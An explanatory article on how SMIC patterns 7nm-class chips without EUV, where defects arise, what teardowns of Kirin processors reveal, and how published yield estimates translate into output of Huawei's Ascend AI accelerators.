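# SMIC's chip yields without EUV and the output of Huawei's Ascend accelerators

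## Huawei, SMIC and the meaning of yield

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, sells AI accelerators under the name Ascend. Accelerators are processors built for the huge numbers of multiplications that AI models require. Huawei now depends on SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) to make its new chips. SMIC is the leading Chinese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its foreign rivals print the finest layers of a chip with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which require extra manufacturing steps and, by most accounts, result in more defective chips.

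The number of working AI chips SMIC can make for Huawei this way largely determines how much computing power China can build for itself, and both sides in the dispute over export controls rely on guesses about it. Neither company publishes its yield, the share of chips that work. Outsiders estimate it from anonymous industry sources, chips that laboratories have bought and cut open, and company announcements. Some avoid relying on yield. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the memory the company can get rather than from the wafers SMIC can process.

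Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs Huawei's chips, including the Kirin processors in its phones, and a foundry manufactures them. Until 2020 that foundry was usually TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest, which also makes accelerators for Nvidia, the American market leader. Other Chinese firms, such as Cambricon and Biren, also design AI chips, but Huawei has the most leverage over SMIC, according to industry sources interviewed for *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

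### From wafer to accelerator

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. The foundry builds many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, layer by layer. The wafer is then sawn into rectangles called dies.

A die must be packaged before a data centre can use it. A packaging plant mounts one or more compute dies on a common base, usually beside stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and wires everything together. The finished package is the accelerator. People use "chip" for both the die and the package, which causes confusion. The Ascend 910C has two compute dies per package, so a million "chips" might mean a million accelerators or enough compute dies for half a million.

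Defects can arise at either stage, so each has its own yield. Die yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work when assembled from good dies.

In CSIS's figures for the 910C, each compute die measures 665.61 mm². The wafer has the area of about 106 dies, but only roughly 80 whole ones fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. A source told CSIS that about 20% of those, or 16 dies, work fully. Each 910C uses two dies, so 16 are enough for eight accelerators. Industry sources say about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, which leaves six that Huawei can sell. Those six contain 12 of the original 80 dies, or 15%.

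If the die yield in this example were 40%, the same wafer would give 12 accelerators. If the die yield stayed at 20% and the packaging yield rose to 90%, it would give about seven. An error in the die yield causes a proportional error in the final count, and outside estimates differ most on the die yield.

### What counts as a working die

CSIS sorts the dies on a wafer into three groups: fully functional, working with degraded performance, and dead. Its 20% figure counts only the first group, and the sizes of the other two are unknown.

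The middle group can be worth a lot of money. Nvidia designs spare circuitry into its chips and can blow tiny fuses to switch off the damaged part of a finished die, then sell it as a slightly weaker product. CSIS reports that when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, only about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects, but the other 58.5% were not all scrap. Huawei's customers show little interest in degraded Ascends, according to CSIS, so the strict count is probably closer to what Huawei can sell. Yield figures for the same wafer can still differ widely depending on whether they include the middle group, and CSIS suspects that this explains why one rival report gives a figure twice its own.

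A yield figure applies only to a particular die on a particular process, not to other products from the same factory. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. CSIS puts SMIC's yield at 50 to 70% for Huawei's phone processors and 20% for the much larger Ascend die. A news story about "SMIC's 7nm yield" is therefore of little use unless it is clear which chip the figure describes.

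### How SMIC came to be Huawei's foundry

In 2020, Huawei had a 7nm AI accelerator lined up for production at TSMC. The timing was good because Beijing had ordered government agencies and many state-owned firms to remove foreign technology within three years. In May 2020, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Huawei, requiring foreign foundries that used American equipment to get a licence to make Huawei's designs. TSMC, which uses such equipment, stopped supplying Huawei that September. CSIS describes the cut-off as temporary because Huawei later obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies.

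SMIC was meanwhile losing its chance at EUV. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines. Deliveries to China seemed close at the start of 2020, according to CSIS's industry sources, and SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with help from European laboratories such as Belgium's IMEC. No machine arrived, and SMIC went ahead with DUV. Its SN2 plant in Shanghai has made 7nm chips since July 2021.

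SMIC had been producing at 7nm for more than a year when the United States introduced broad export controls on 7 October 2022. The controls had two parts, and both matter to Ascend. The first barred the sale to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to consider Huawei. Nvidia reduced the effect for a year by selling versions that fell below the thresholds, until Washington closed that gap in October 2023. The second part restricted equipment for making advanced chips, with some tools barred from the whole country and others only from certain buyers or uses.

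The Dutch government followed in mid-2023 with controls on DUV machines, which SMIC had anticipated by stockpiling them. CSIS attributes the later limits on SMIC's 7nm expansion to a shortage of American tools for etching, depositing thin films, and inspecting and measuring wafers, rather than to lithography. A shortage of inspection tools directly hurts yield, because engineers have to find defects before they can fix them.

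This suggests that the lack of EUV is not the only reason for SMIC's low yield, although the figures are often read that way. TSMC's first 7nm process also used only DUV. SMIC has for years also been short of other equipment and of experience with high-volume production, and a single yield figure reflects the combined effect of all these shortages. Washington has since added controls on HBM, in December 2024, and on foundry work for Chinese AI chip designers, in January 2025.

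### What "7nm" and "5nm" refer to

Process node names such as "7nm" and "5nm" are best read as names for manufacturing generations, and each foundry picks its own. The names once followed a real dimension, roughly the length of a transistor's gate. That link broke decades ago, but the numbers kept shrinking. No part of a 7nm chip has to measure seven nanometres, and on TSMC's 7nm process the tightest metal lines repeat about every 40 nm.

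SMIC's internal process names are more useful than nanometre labels. N+2 is its second-generation 7nm-class process, used in Huawei phones since 2023 and in the Ascend 910-series dies that SMIC makes. Sources label its successor, N+3, inconsistently. Many analysts call it 5nm-class. CSIS, writing before N+3 products were on sale, expected SMIC to reach "perhaps a flawed 5 nm technology node". Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one passage and "5–7 nm-class" in another. According to teardowns, its density is close to that of TSMC's N6, a late refinement of TSMC's 7nm generation. An estimate of SMIC's "5nm yield" and an estimate of its yield on "advanced 7nm" may therefore refer to the same production line.

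Transistor density is a better measure of a process than its name. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin generation. But Huawei's own roadmap, which Epoch AI also cites, lists 155 million per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip. SMIC has nothing denser than N+3 in mass production, so the two figures were presumably counted differently.

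### The Ascend accelerators

Four products account for nearly all the estimates of Huawei's output.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | Process | Memory | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | One, about 665 mm² | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7nm | 64 GB HBM | About 2023 |
| Ascend 910C | Two, about 665 mm² each | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7nm | 128 GB HBM | Mass production from Q1 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | Two, about 400 mm² each | SMIC N+3 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s; type uncertain | Q1 2026 |
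| Ascend 950DT | Two, about 400 mm² each | SMIC N+3 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s; also a 96 GB version | Planned for Q4 2026; in use by September 2026 |

The die sizes and most of the process information come from CSIS and Epoch AI. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) gives the date for the 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. The memory figures and planned quarters for the 950 series match the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025, as summarised in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The date for the 910B is the least certain entry, because that chip reached customers without much of a public launch.

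The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die but different memory. Huawei aims the PR at recommendation systems and at prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. The DT is for training and for decoding, the stage in which the model produces its answer word by word, and both need faster memory. Converge Digest, reporting on the 2025 roadmap, described the memory in both chips as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts that the PR uses HBM, because the memory in a purported photograph of the package sits too far from the compute dies and the chip's modest bandwidth suggests LPDDR, a cheaper low-power memory.

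The table shows that Huawei reduced the compute silicon in each accelerator from about 1,330 mm² in the 910C to about 800 mm² in the 950 series. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because smaller dies are less likely to contain defects and the 950 has to rely much more on SMIC, whereas TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies. This explanation is inferred from the design, and Huawei has not confirmed it.

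### The roadmap of September 2026

Huawei has since moved its schedule forward. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the company planned to release the 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. On 17 September 2026, at the annual Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai, rotating chairman Wang Tao split the 960 into two products. According to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029.

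The planned quarters for the 950 series in the table still stand, although the 950DT seems to have arrived earlier than planned. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a Shanghai cluster with room for 1,024 of these accelerators that opened in September, and another that began operating in the southern port of Shantou in November. Huawei set 30 September as the start date for commercial cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters in China, and 30 November for foreign markets, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

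An earlier launch does not necessarily mean that SMIC has a better process, since Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3, just like the 950. According to the specifications in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), the 960DT should have twice the computing power of the 950DT and carry 288 GB of memory. Without a gain in transistor density, Huawei would have to get most of that doubling from larger dies or more dies per package, and either would require more working silicon from SMIC for each accelerator. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread from manufacturing to AI* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presents the new schedule as part of a national advance, but it also quotes the economist Liu Gang as saying that advanced manufacturing is still a key area in which China lags.

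Launch dates also don't show how many accelerators Huawei has made, and its public remarks on quantity are hard to interpret. Wang told the same conference that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", large groups of accelerators linked to act as one machine. 董 takes these to be Ascend 950 systems, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. The 950 machine that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 held 1,024 accelerators, so a thousand of those would need about a million, nearly as many 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. A thousand 910C supernodes, with 384 accelerators each, would need 384,000. Unless most of the 950 systems were much smaller than the one exhibited, TechNode's version is much more plausible.

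## How SMIC patterns chips without EUV and where defects arise

To pattern each layer of a chip, a foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and washes away part of the film to leave a stencil. An etching machine then cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The finest lines of a 7nm-class chip are too close together for DUV light to print in a single exposure, so SMIC builds them indirectly, through extra coatings and etches, each of which can ruin dies.

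### Why one exposure is too coarse

The Rayleigh criterion, set out in ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens collects. k₁ represents everything else about the process and cannot physically fall below 0.25.

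The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The formula then gives a limit of about 36 nm. *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*, published by the optics society SPIE, puts it at 38 nm. Each line needs a gap of similar width beside it, so the pitch, the distance at which lines repeat, must be at least 72 to 76 nm. The tightest wiring in SMIC's N+3 process has a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the minimum for a single exposure.

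EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and prints fine lines directly. In *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026), Yang, Ren and colleagues at Fudan University put the practical limit of standard EUV machines at a pitch of 26 nm for simple parallel lines, while DUV with quadruple patterning reaches 20 nm. They also rank DUV as the cheaper of the two, though they count yield separately from cost. DUV can therefore draw lines as fine as SMIC needs, but doing so is difficult because it takes many operations whose results have to fit together precisely.

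### From one line to four

The obvious workaround is to print half the lines with one mask and the other half, in the gaps, with a second. But the second exposure must then land within a few nanometres of the right place. Self-aligned double patterning avoids this by growing the extra lines on the sides of the first ones. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe the sequence:

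1. The foundry prints widely spaced lines in the ordinary way and etches them into a temporary layer. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
2. It coats everything, including the sides of the mandrels, with a thin film of even thickness.
3. It etches straight down. This strips the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them, but leaves it standing on the sidewalls. The upright strips that remain are the spacers.
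4. It removes the mandrels with a chemical process that doesn't attack the spacers. Each mandrel had two sides, so there are now twice as many lines at half the pitch.
5. It etches the pattern into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the cycle, using the first set of spacers as mandrels for a second set. On the test wafers that Pflüger and colleagues studied, this reduced a 128 nm pitch to 64 nm and then to 32 nm.

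The spacers run all the way round each mandrel, so they form closed loops rather than a circuit. A further mask, called the block mask or cut mask, has to mark where the lines should end. Designers also have to adapt the first mask. In the metal-wiring version described in Siemens' *Self aligned double patterning part one* (2015), they lengthen the wanted shape and add a dummy line that isn't part of the circuit. The spacers in this version become the insulation, and copper fills the spaces between them.

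The "quadruple" in self-aligned quadruple patterning refers to the number of lines, not exposures. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* gives an example that starts with a single DUV exposure at a pitch of 90 nm. The researchers transferred that pattern into a mandrel, deposited silicon dioxide, etched it with a fluorine plasma, stripped the mandrel with an oxygen plasma and cleaned the wafer in dilute acid. They then deposited more silicon dioxide, etched it, stripped a second mandrel with chlorine and cut the pattern into silicon nitride and finally silicon. The single exposure is followed by more than half a dozen etches, even before any cut mask.

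The extra work therefore falls mostly on deposition and etching machines, which are among the tools that CSIS found SMIC to be short of.

SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker, has patented a variation on the method that makes the cuts earlier. According to chentfred in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, the foundry would cut the first spacers before depositing the second set, whereas the classical method builds the second set directly on uncut lines. The patent is not evidence that SMIC uses the technique in production.

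### How extra steps cost working dies

The simplest way to lose a die is through a stray particle, which can bridge two wires or block the opening for a third if it lands during deposition or etching. Every additional operation increases the chance of this happening. Cutress (2020) argues in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* that one EUV step can replace about four DUV steps, which removes the defects those steps would have caused.

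Misalignment can be a problem even when nothing visibly goes wrong. The spacers align themselves to the mandrels, but the cut mask and the vias (the vertical connections between layers) must still be positioned accurately. Yang and colleagues simulated this for the lowest metal layer of hypothetical future chips, at pitches from 24 to 34 nm. For each design, they ran 100 trials with small random errors in exposure, mask position and film thickness. A trial failed if a via covered less than 70% of its target, if a cut left metal behind or cut into a power line, if two cuts came within 8 nm of each other, or if the edge of a line strayed beyond its limit, which was half a nanometre in one direction.

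Three reference designs passed 75, 80 and 85 of the 100 trials. These figures are useful only for comparing designs, because the simulation used exploratory thresholds and a newer type of transistor than SMIC's. The trials still show that a single layer can fail in many ways without contamination.

Errors in line width are worse in quadruple patterning than in ordinary printing because they carry through to later steps. With the 128 nm starting pitch again, mandrels 48 nm wide and two sets of spacers 16 nm thick produce 16 nm lines with 16 nm gaps. If the mandrels come out at 50 nm instead, the gaps that form where the mandrels stood grow to 18 nm, those in the old spaces between mandrels shrink to 14 nm, and the remaining gaps stay at 16 nm. The 2 nm error in the first exposure has become a 4 nm difference between gap widths in the finished pattern, although the average pitch is still exactly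 32 nm.

Engineers call this unevenness pitchwalk. According to Pflüger and colleagues, small differences in spacing can produce large differences in etch depth when the lines serve as a stencil for the next layer. Transistors that should be identical then have different shapes. Good process control can keep the effect small. The researchers in the SPIE example reduced average pitchwalk to 0.5 nm, but the roughness of the line edges remained above target.

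Etching also causes defects. It has to remove one material completely and leave the adjacent material intact, in trenches only a few dozen atoms wide. Etching leaves residue if it stops too early, and damages structures that earlier steps built correctly if it runs too long.

Small losses like these compound. If multi-patterning added 40 steps and each left 99.5% of the dies intact, both invented numbers, about 82% of the dies (0.995⁴⁰) would survive all 40. At 99.9% per step, 96% would survive, and at 99%, only 67%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which pitchwalk shows they are not, but it explains why a foundry cares about losses too small to notice at any one machine.

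A full process also has far more than 40 steps. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, lists hundreds of steps for SMIC's N+2. If there were 500 (again an invented number) and 99.5% of dies survived each one, only 8% would survive them all. For half to survive, the average survival rate per step would have to be about 99.86%.

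### What laboratories found inside SMIC's chips

SMIC doesn't publish the dimensions of its processes. Laboratories work them out by buying a phone, removing the processor, slicing it and measuring the slices under an electron microscope.

N+2 came to light this way in September 2023. TechInsights examined the Kirin 9000s processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a die of 107 mm² with markings that pointed to SMIC. Its first measurements showed features finer than SMIC's 14nm process could make but coarser than those of 5nm chips. The spacing of the gates, fins and lower metal layers then placed it in the 7nm class. (Fins are the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the body of each transistor, and gates are the strips across them that switch the current.)

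N+3 followed in late 2025, in the Kirin 9030 of the Mate 80 series. The most detailed public measurements come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how the firm's laboratory cut thin sections through the chip's logic and memory, both along and across the gates, and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. The team did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, for comparison.

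| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Lowest metal layer (M0) pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | about 42 nm | 38 nm | about 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | about 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
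| Million transistors per mm² | – | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The approximate N+2 pitches follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give. N+3 is about 5% denser than N6, and its standard cells take up roughly 18% less area than those of N+2.

The fins, the gates and metal layers M0 to M3, all at the bottom of the chip, are too fine to pattern with a single DUV exposure. Most of the layers need only one exposure, because the pitch is 80 nm or more from M4 upwards.

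N+3 differs most from its predecessor at M0. Double patterning can produce the predecessor's 40 nm pitch but not N+3's 32.5 nm, so SMIC has apparently added a second spacer cycle. Ahmad and Wagner found that the wire widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which supports this explanation because quadruple patterning produces that kind of repeating unevenness. M1 and M2 are consistent with double patterning. On N6, none of the metal layers they examined requires quadruple patterning.

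The fin patterning was harder to work out. In the processor cores, the spacing between groups of fins alternated, which might have come from two different mandrel pitches, but that would be an odd and complicated design. The memory cells have a more complex pattern, and the only simple arrangement that fitted both them and the cores was a mandrel pitch of 128 nm, quartered to 32 nm. This is the same sequence as on the test wafers of Pflüger and colleagues.

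Patterning accounts for only some of the density. SMIC also places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which N6 doesn't do, and leaves narrower breaks between neighbouring cells than older processes did. These choices save area at any given pitch but make the process harder to control.

The M0 figure is tighter than the 36 nm on Intel's newest processors, made on its 18A process, but the comparison is misleading. M0 only carries short connections inside a cell, and Intel can use a looser M0 because 18A moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. SemiAnalysis used the comparison in its headline, then called it cherry-picked.

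The two laboratories agree on what N+3 is. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described it as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm class, with meaningful density gains over N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) added a study of structures and materials. Its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the order of manufacturing steps, the pitch of every metal layer and the complete set of masks. TechInsights sells those measurements to subscribers, so outsiders can't readily check the SemiAnalysis figures against them.

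SemiAnalysis measured a gate pitch almost 10% tighter than N+2's, so at least part of the early commentary on the first TechInsights results was wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* had inferred from the wording of those results that fin and gate pitch had hardly changed since N+2 and that SMIC's gains came from the wiring.

### What a teardown cannot show

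A teardown reveals a chip's geometry, from which an expert can reconstruct a likely sequence of manufacturing steps. It does not directly measure yield, because every chip that reaches a laboratory has already passed SMIC's tests and spent time in a working phone. A process that yields 20% and one that yields 80% could produce identical samples.

Ahmad and Wagner measured the fins from only a few cuts and caution that the absolute numbers are approximate. They also decline to say which layers of N6 used EUV, because the images show whether a layer was double or quadruple patterned but not which wavelength was used. The same limit must apply to images of SMIC's chip. The belief that N+3 uses only DUV rests mainly on SMIC having no EUV machines for production. The measured dimensions are consistent with this but do not prove it.

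Some visible features of the Kirin 9030 hint at manufacturing difficulty. Its M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those of M1 and M2, and the lining material forms a thick foot at their base. Some narrowing is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without voids, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the tight pitch. The fins are taller and thinner than those of N6, with a height-to-width ratio of about 9.5, compared with 7.8. This shape gives better control of the current, but if a foundry takes it too far, the fins become fragile and yield falls.

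TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its tight metal pitch. He based this on the dimensions and gave no measured yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would mean low yields on such large dies. Huawei has since put the Ascend 950DT, which Epoch AI places on N+3, into working clusters, so that conclusion was evidently too strong, although the yield could still be as poor as TechInsights feared.

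### Finding defects takes tools and wafers

New processes start with poor yields. Engineers raise yields by finding out what makes dies fail, tracing the cause to a particular step, changing that step and checking whether the change worked. They depend on inspection tools, which detect particles and broken patterns, and on metrology tools, which measure widths, thicknesses and alignment.

CSIS's sources named a shortage of inspection tools as an important reason why SMIC had failed to raise its yield. If an etching chamber starts to shed particles, a factory that inspects wafers straight after that step can catch the problem within hours. Without enough tools, it may not find out until the final electrical test weeks later, when every wafer that has gone through the chamber is suspect.

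The shortage matters more with multi-patterning because engineers use measurements from one step to correct later ones. If they find that the mandrels are 2 nm too wide, for example, they can adjust a later step to compensate. The SPIE paper describes a similar method, which feeds measurements forward to reduce pitchwalk, and lists reliance on measurement among the most important factors in making quadruple patterning work.

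Pitchwalk is hard to measure even in well-equipped laboratories. Pflüger and colleagues used X-rays from an electron storage ring in Berlin and still had an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 nm, which is about as large as the errors a factory needs to detect. They also point out that no single method is enough, because microscopes resolve individual lines only over tiny areas, while scattering methods cover large areas but give only averages.

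China's own toolmakers can fill only part of the gap. Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* puts the domestic share at 25% in metrology and 18% in lithography, compared with more than 40% in etching and deposition. Yole Group, a market research firm, also describes China's high-end metrology as dependent on imports. These shares cover the whole industry, including plants that make much simpler chips, so SMIC's most advanced lines probably rely even more on foreign tools. According to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026), the critical barrier is the lack of a close feedback loop between toolmakers and factories. Toolmakers need production data to improve their machines, but a factory with scarce capacity has reason to keep unproven machines away from its best products.

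Low production volume also slows learning. A plant that processes ten times as many wafers will see a one-in-a-thousand fault ten times as often and can recognise the pattern sooner. As TSMC wrote in *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020), "The more chips you make, the more you learn". TSMC took 27 months to make its first billion good 7nm dies, for more than 100 products from dozens of customers. SMIC has had fewer wafers and a much narrower range of designs to learn from. CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise as output grew and more equipment arrived, so an estimate from early 2025 may well be out of date.

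### TSMC's 7nm process also used DUV

TSMC's 7nm process is the best check on how much SMIC's lack of EUV machines matters. Its first version, N7, used DUV light from argon-fluoride lasers (Shilov 2018, *TSMC*) and entered volume production in April 2018. Three quarters later, its defect density had fallen to 0.09 per square centimetre, according to Cutress, who regards anything below 0.5 as usually good. TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity* describes this as the company's fastest reduction in defect density to that point.

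TSMC then used EUV on some layers in a version called N7+. The new process needed fewer masks, but TSMC described its defect density as similar to N7's and announced separately that the yields of the two matched. CSIS argues that SMIC is unlikely to equal TSMC's best 7nm yields because TSMC achieved those with EUV. TSMC's statements suggest that EUV made little difference to yields at this stage, but TSMC was promoting both processes and gave no yield figures.

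N+2 has a lowest metal pitch of about 40 nm, like N7, so a DUV-only process of that class can reach high yields. SMIC's yield on Ascend dies is still low after more than three years of 7nm production, so much of the problem must come from handicaps other than the lack of EUV. Nobody outside SMIC has the data to say how much each contributes.

The comparison with TSMC is less reassuring for N+3, because TSMC never had to quadruple-pattern its metal at 32.5 nm to reach this density. Its N6 process reaches it with looser wiring and, according to TSMC, with EUV in place of some DUV layers. TSMC used EUV more widely at 5nm, and defect density was lower than N7's had been at the same stage. Cutress thinks this may be partly because 5nm took fewer steps.

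SMIC would also find it harder to increase density further. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible successor to N+3 with about the density of TSMC's N5. M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm, so it too would need quadruple patterning. M1 would probably need it as well unless SMIC accepted less flexible wiring.

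## From defect density to good Ascend dies

A foundry's yield depends on the size of the chip it is making, so engineers compare processes by defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, but analysts can infer it from a chip's estimated yield and size. They can then check estimates for different chips against each other and against TSMC.

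### The yield formula

The simplest formula assumes that defects land at random and that one is enough to kill a die:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the die yield, A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the defect density, so A × D is the average number of defects per die. If that average is 1, the yield is still 37%, because some dies have two or three defects and others have none. This is the Poisson model, which *SIAM* (2021), a paper on AI chips built from several small dies, uses to estimate manufacturing costs.

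Real defects tend to cluster, so some land on dies that another defect has already ruined, leaving more dies free of defects. As de Sousa points out in *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect*, clustering therefore raises the yield for a given defect density.

### What each yield estimate implies

The compute die of the Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, which gives the 665.61 mm² that CSIS uses. A standard approximation, which appears in the work of Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, reproduces CSIS's figure of about 80 dies per wafer:

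N = π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is in square millimetres. The first term, the wafer's area divided by the die's, is 106. The second subtracts 26 for the dies that would hang over the edge. The formula ignores the die's shape and the narrow gaps where the saw cuts, so the true number could be a few higher or lower.

Rearranging the yield formula gives D = −ln(Y) / A. For a yield of 20%, −ln(0.20) is 1.61, and dividing by 6.656 cm² gives about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The table lists the defect densities for three other yield figures: Mizuho Securities' estimate of about 30%, reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025); the Financial Times's 40%, which Fortune (2025) compared with the CSIS figure; and Huawei's reported goal of 60%, from Tsai and Li of DIGITIMES Asia.

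| Figure | Die yield | Implied defects per cm² | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 20% | 0.24 | 16 |
| Mizuho | 30% | 0.18 | 24 |
| Financial Times | 40% | 0.14 | 32 |
| Huawei's goal | 60% | 0.08 | 48 |

SMIC would need to remove only 43% of its defects to double the yield from 20% to 40%. Because yield depends exponentially on defect density, large dies are very sensitive to small changes in the factory. This is one reason estimates made a few months apart can differ so much without either being wrong.

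The 60% goal would require a lower defect density than the 0.09 that TSMC reported for N7, at which a die of this size would yield 55%. The 60% probably includes partly working dies, though Huawei may have hoped that SMIC would surpass TSMC's N7 line of early 2019 with worse equipment.

Much of the reason for the 20% yield is the size of the Ascend die. The defect density behind that yield, 0.24 per square centimetre, is less than half of Cutress's threshold for a good process, and a 100 mm² chip would yield 79% at that density. A wafer of the original Ascend 910's compute dies, which TSMC made at 456.25 mm², would hold about 123 dies, of which about 41 would be good. The 910B's die is 46% larger, and a wafer would yield only 16 good ones. A 400 mm² die, the size Epoch AI gives for the Ascend 950, would yield 38% at the same density, though SMIC makes that chip on a different process.

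### The check against phone chips

SMIC also makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors on N+2, and CSIS puts their yield at 50 to 70%. If the Kirin and Ascend dies have the same defect density, either yield can be calculated from the other and the two die areas. CSIS doesn't say which Kirin it means. The Kirin 9000s of 2023 is 107 mm², but the first calculation here assumes that the range describes a larger successor of 137 mm².

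A 137 mm² phone die that yields 70% implies a defect density of about 0.26 per cm². At that density, the Ascend die would yield about 18%, close to CSIS's 20%. If the phone die yields only 50%, the implied density is about 0.51 per cm², and the Ascend yield falls to about 3%, or three good dies per wafer. The yield drops so steeply because the Ascend die has 4.86 times the area, so its yield is the phone yield raised to the power of 4.86.

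If defects are purely random, only the top of CSIS's phone range fits its Ascend figure. An Ascend yield of 20% implies a phone yield of 72%, slightly above the range. The fit is worse if CSIS meant the 107 mm² phone chip. An Ascend yield of 20% would then imply a phone yield of 77%, and a phone yield of 70% would imply an Ascend yield of only 11%.

Clustering narrows this gap. *Yield Models*, a set of teaching notes, describes the Poisson formula as accurate for dies of up to about 25 mm² but likely to underestimate the yield of large ones, and the Ascend die is 27 times that size. The usual replacement is the negative binomial formula:

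Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

The clustering parameter α is small when defects bunch tightly. As it grows, the result approaches the Poisson one. Du and colleagues use values between 1 and 8 for three older processes, from 65 nm to 28 nm. SMIC's value is unknown, but an α of 2 is enough to show the effect on a 137 mm² phone chip:

| Phone-chip yield | Implied Ascend yield, random defects | Implied Ascend yield, clustered defects (α = 2) |
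|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 11% |
| 60% | 8% | 17% |
| 70% | 18% | 26% |

With this much clustering, an Ascend yield of 20% corresponds to a phone yield of 64%, well inside CSIS's range, or 70% for the 107 mm² chip, just inside it. So CSIS's two figures are compatible if SMIC's defects cluster, although a phone yield near 50% would be hard to reconcile with 20% on the Ascend unless the clustering were even stronger.

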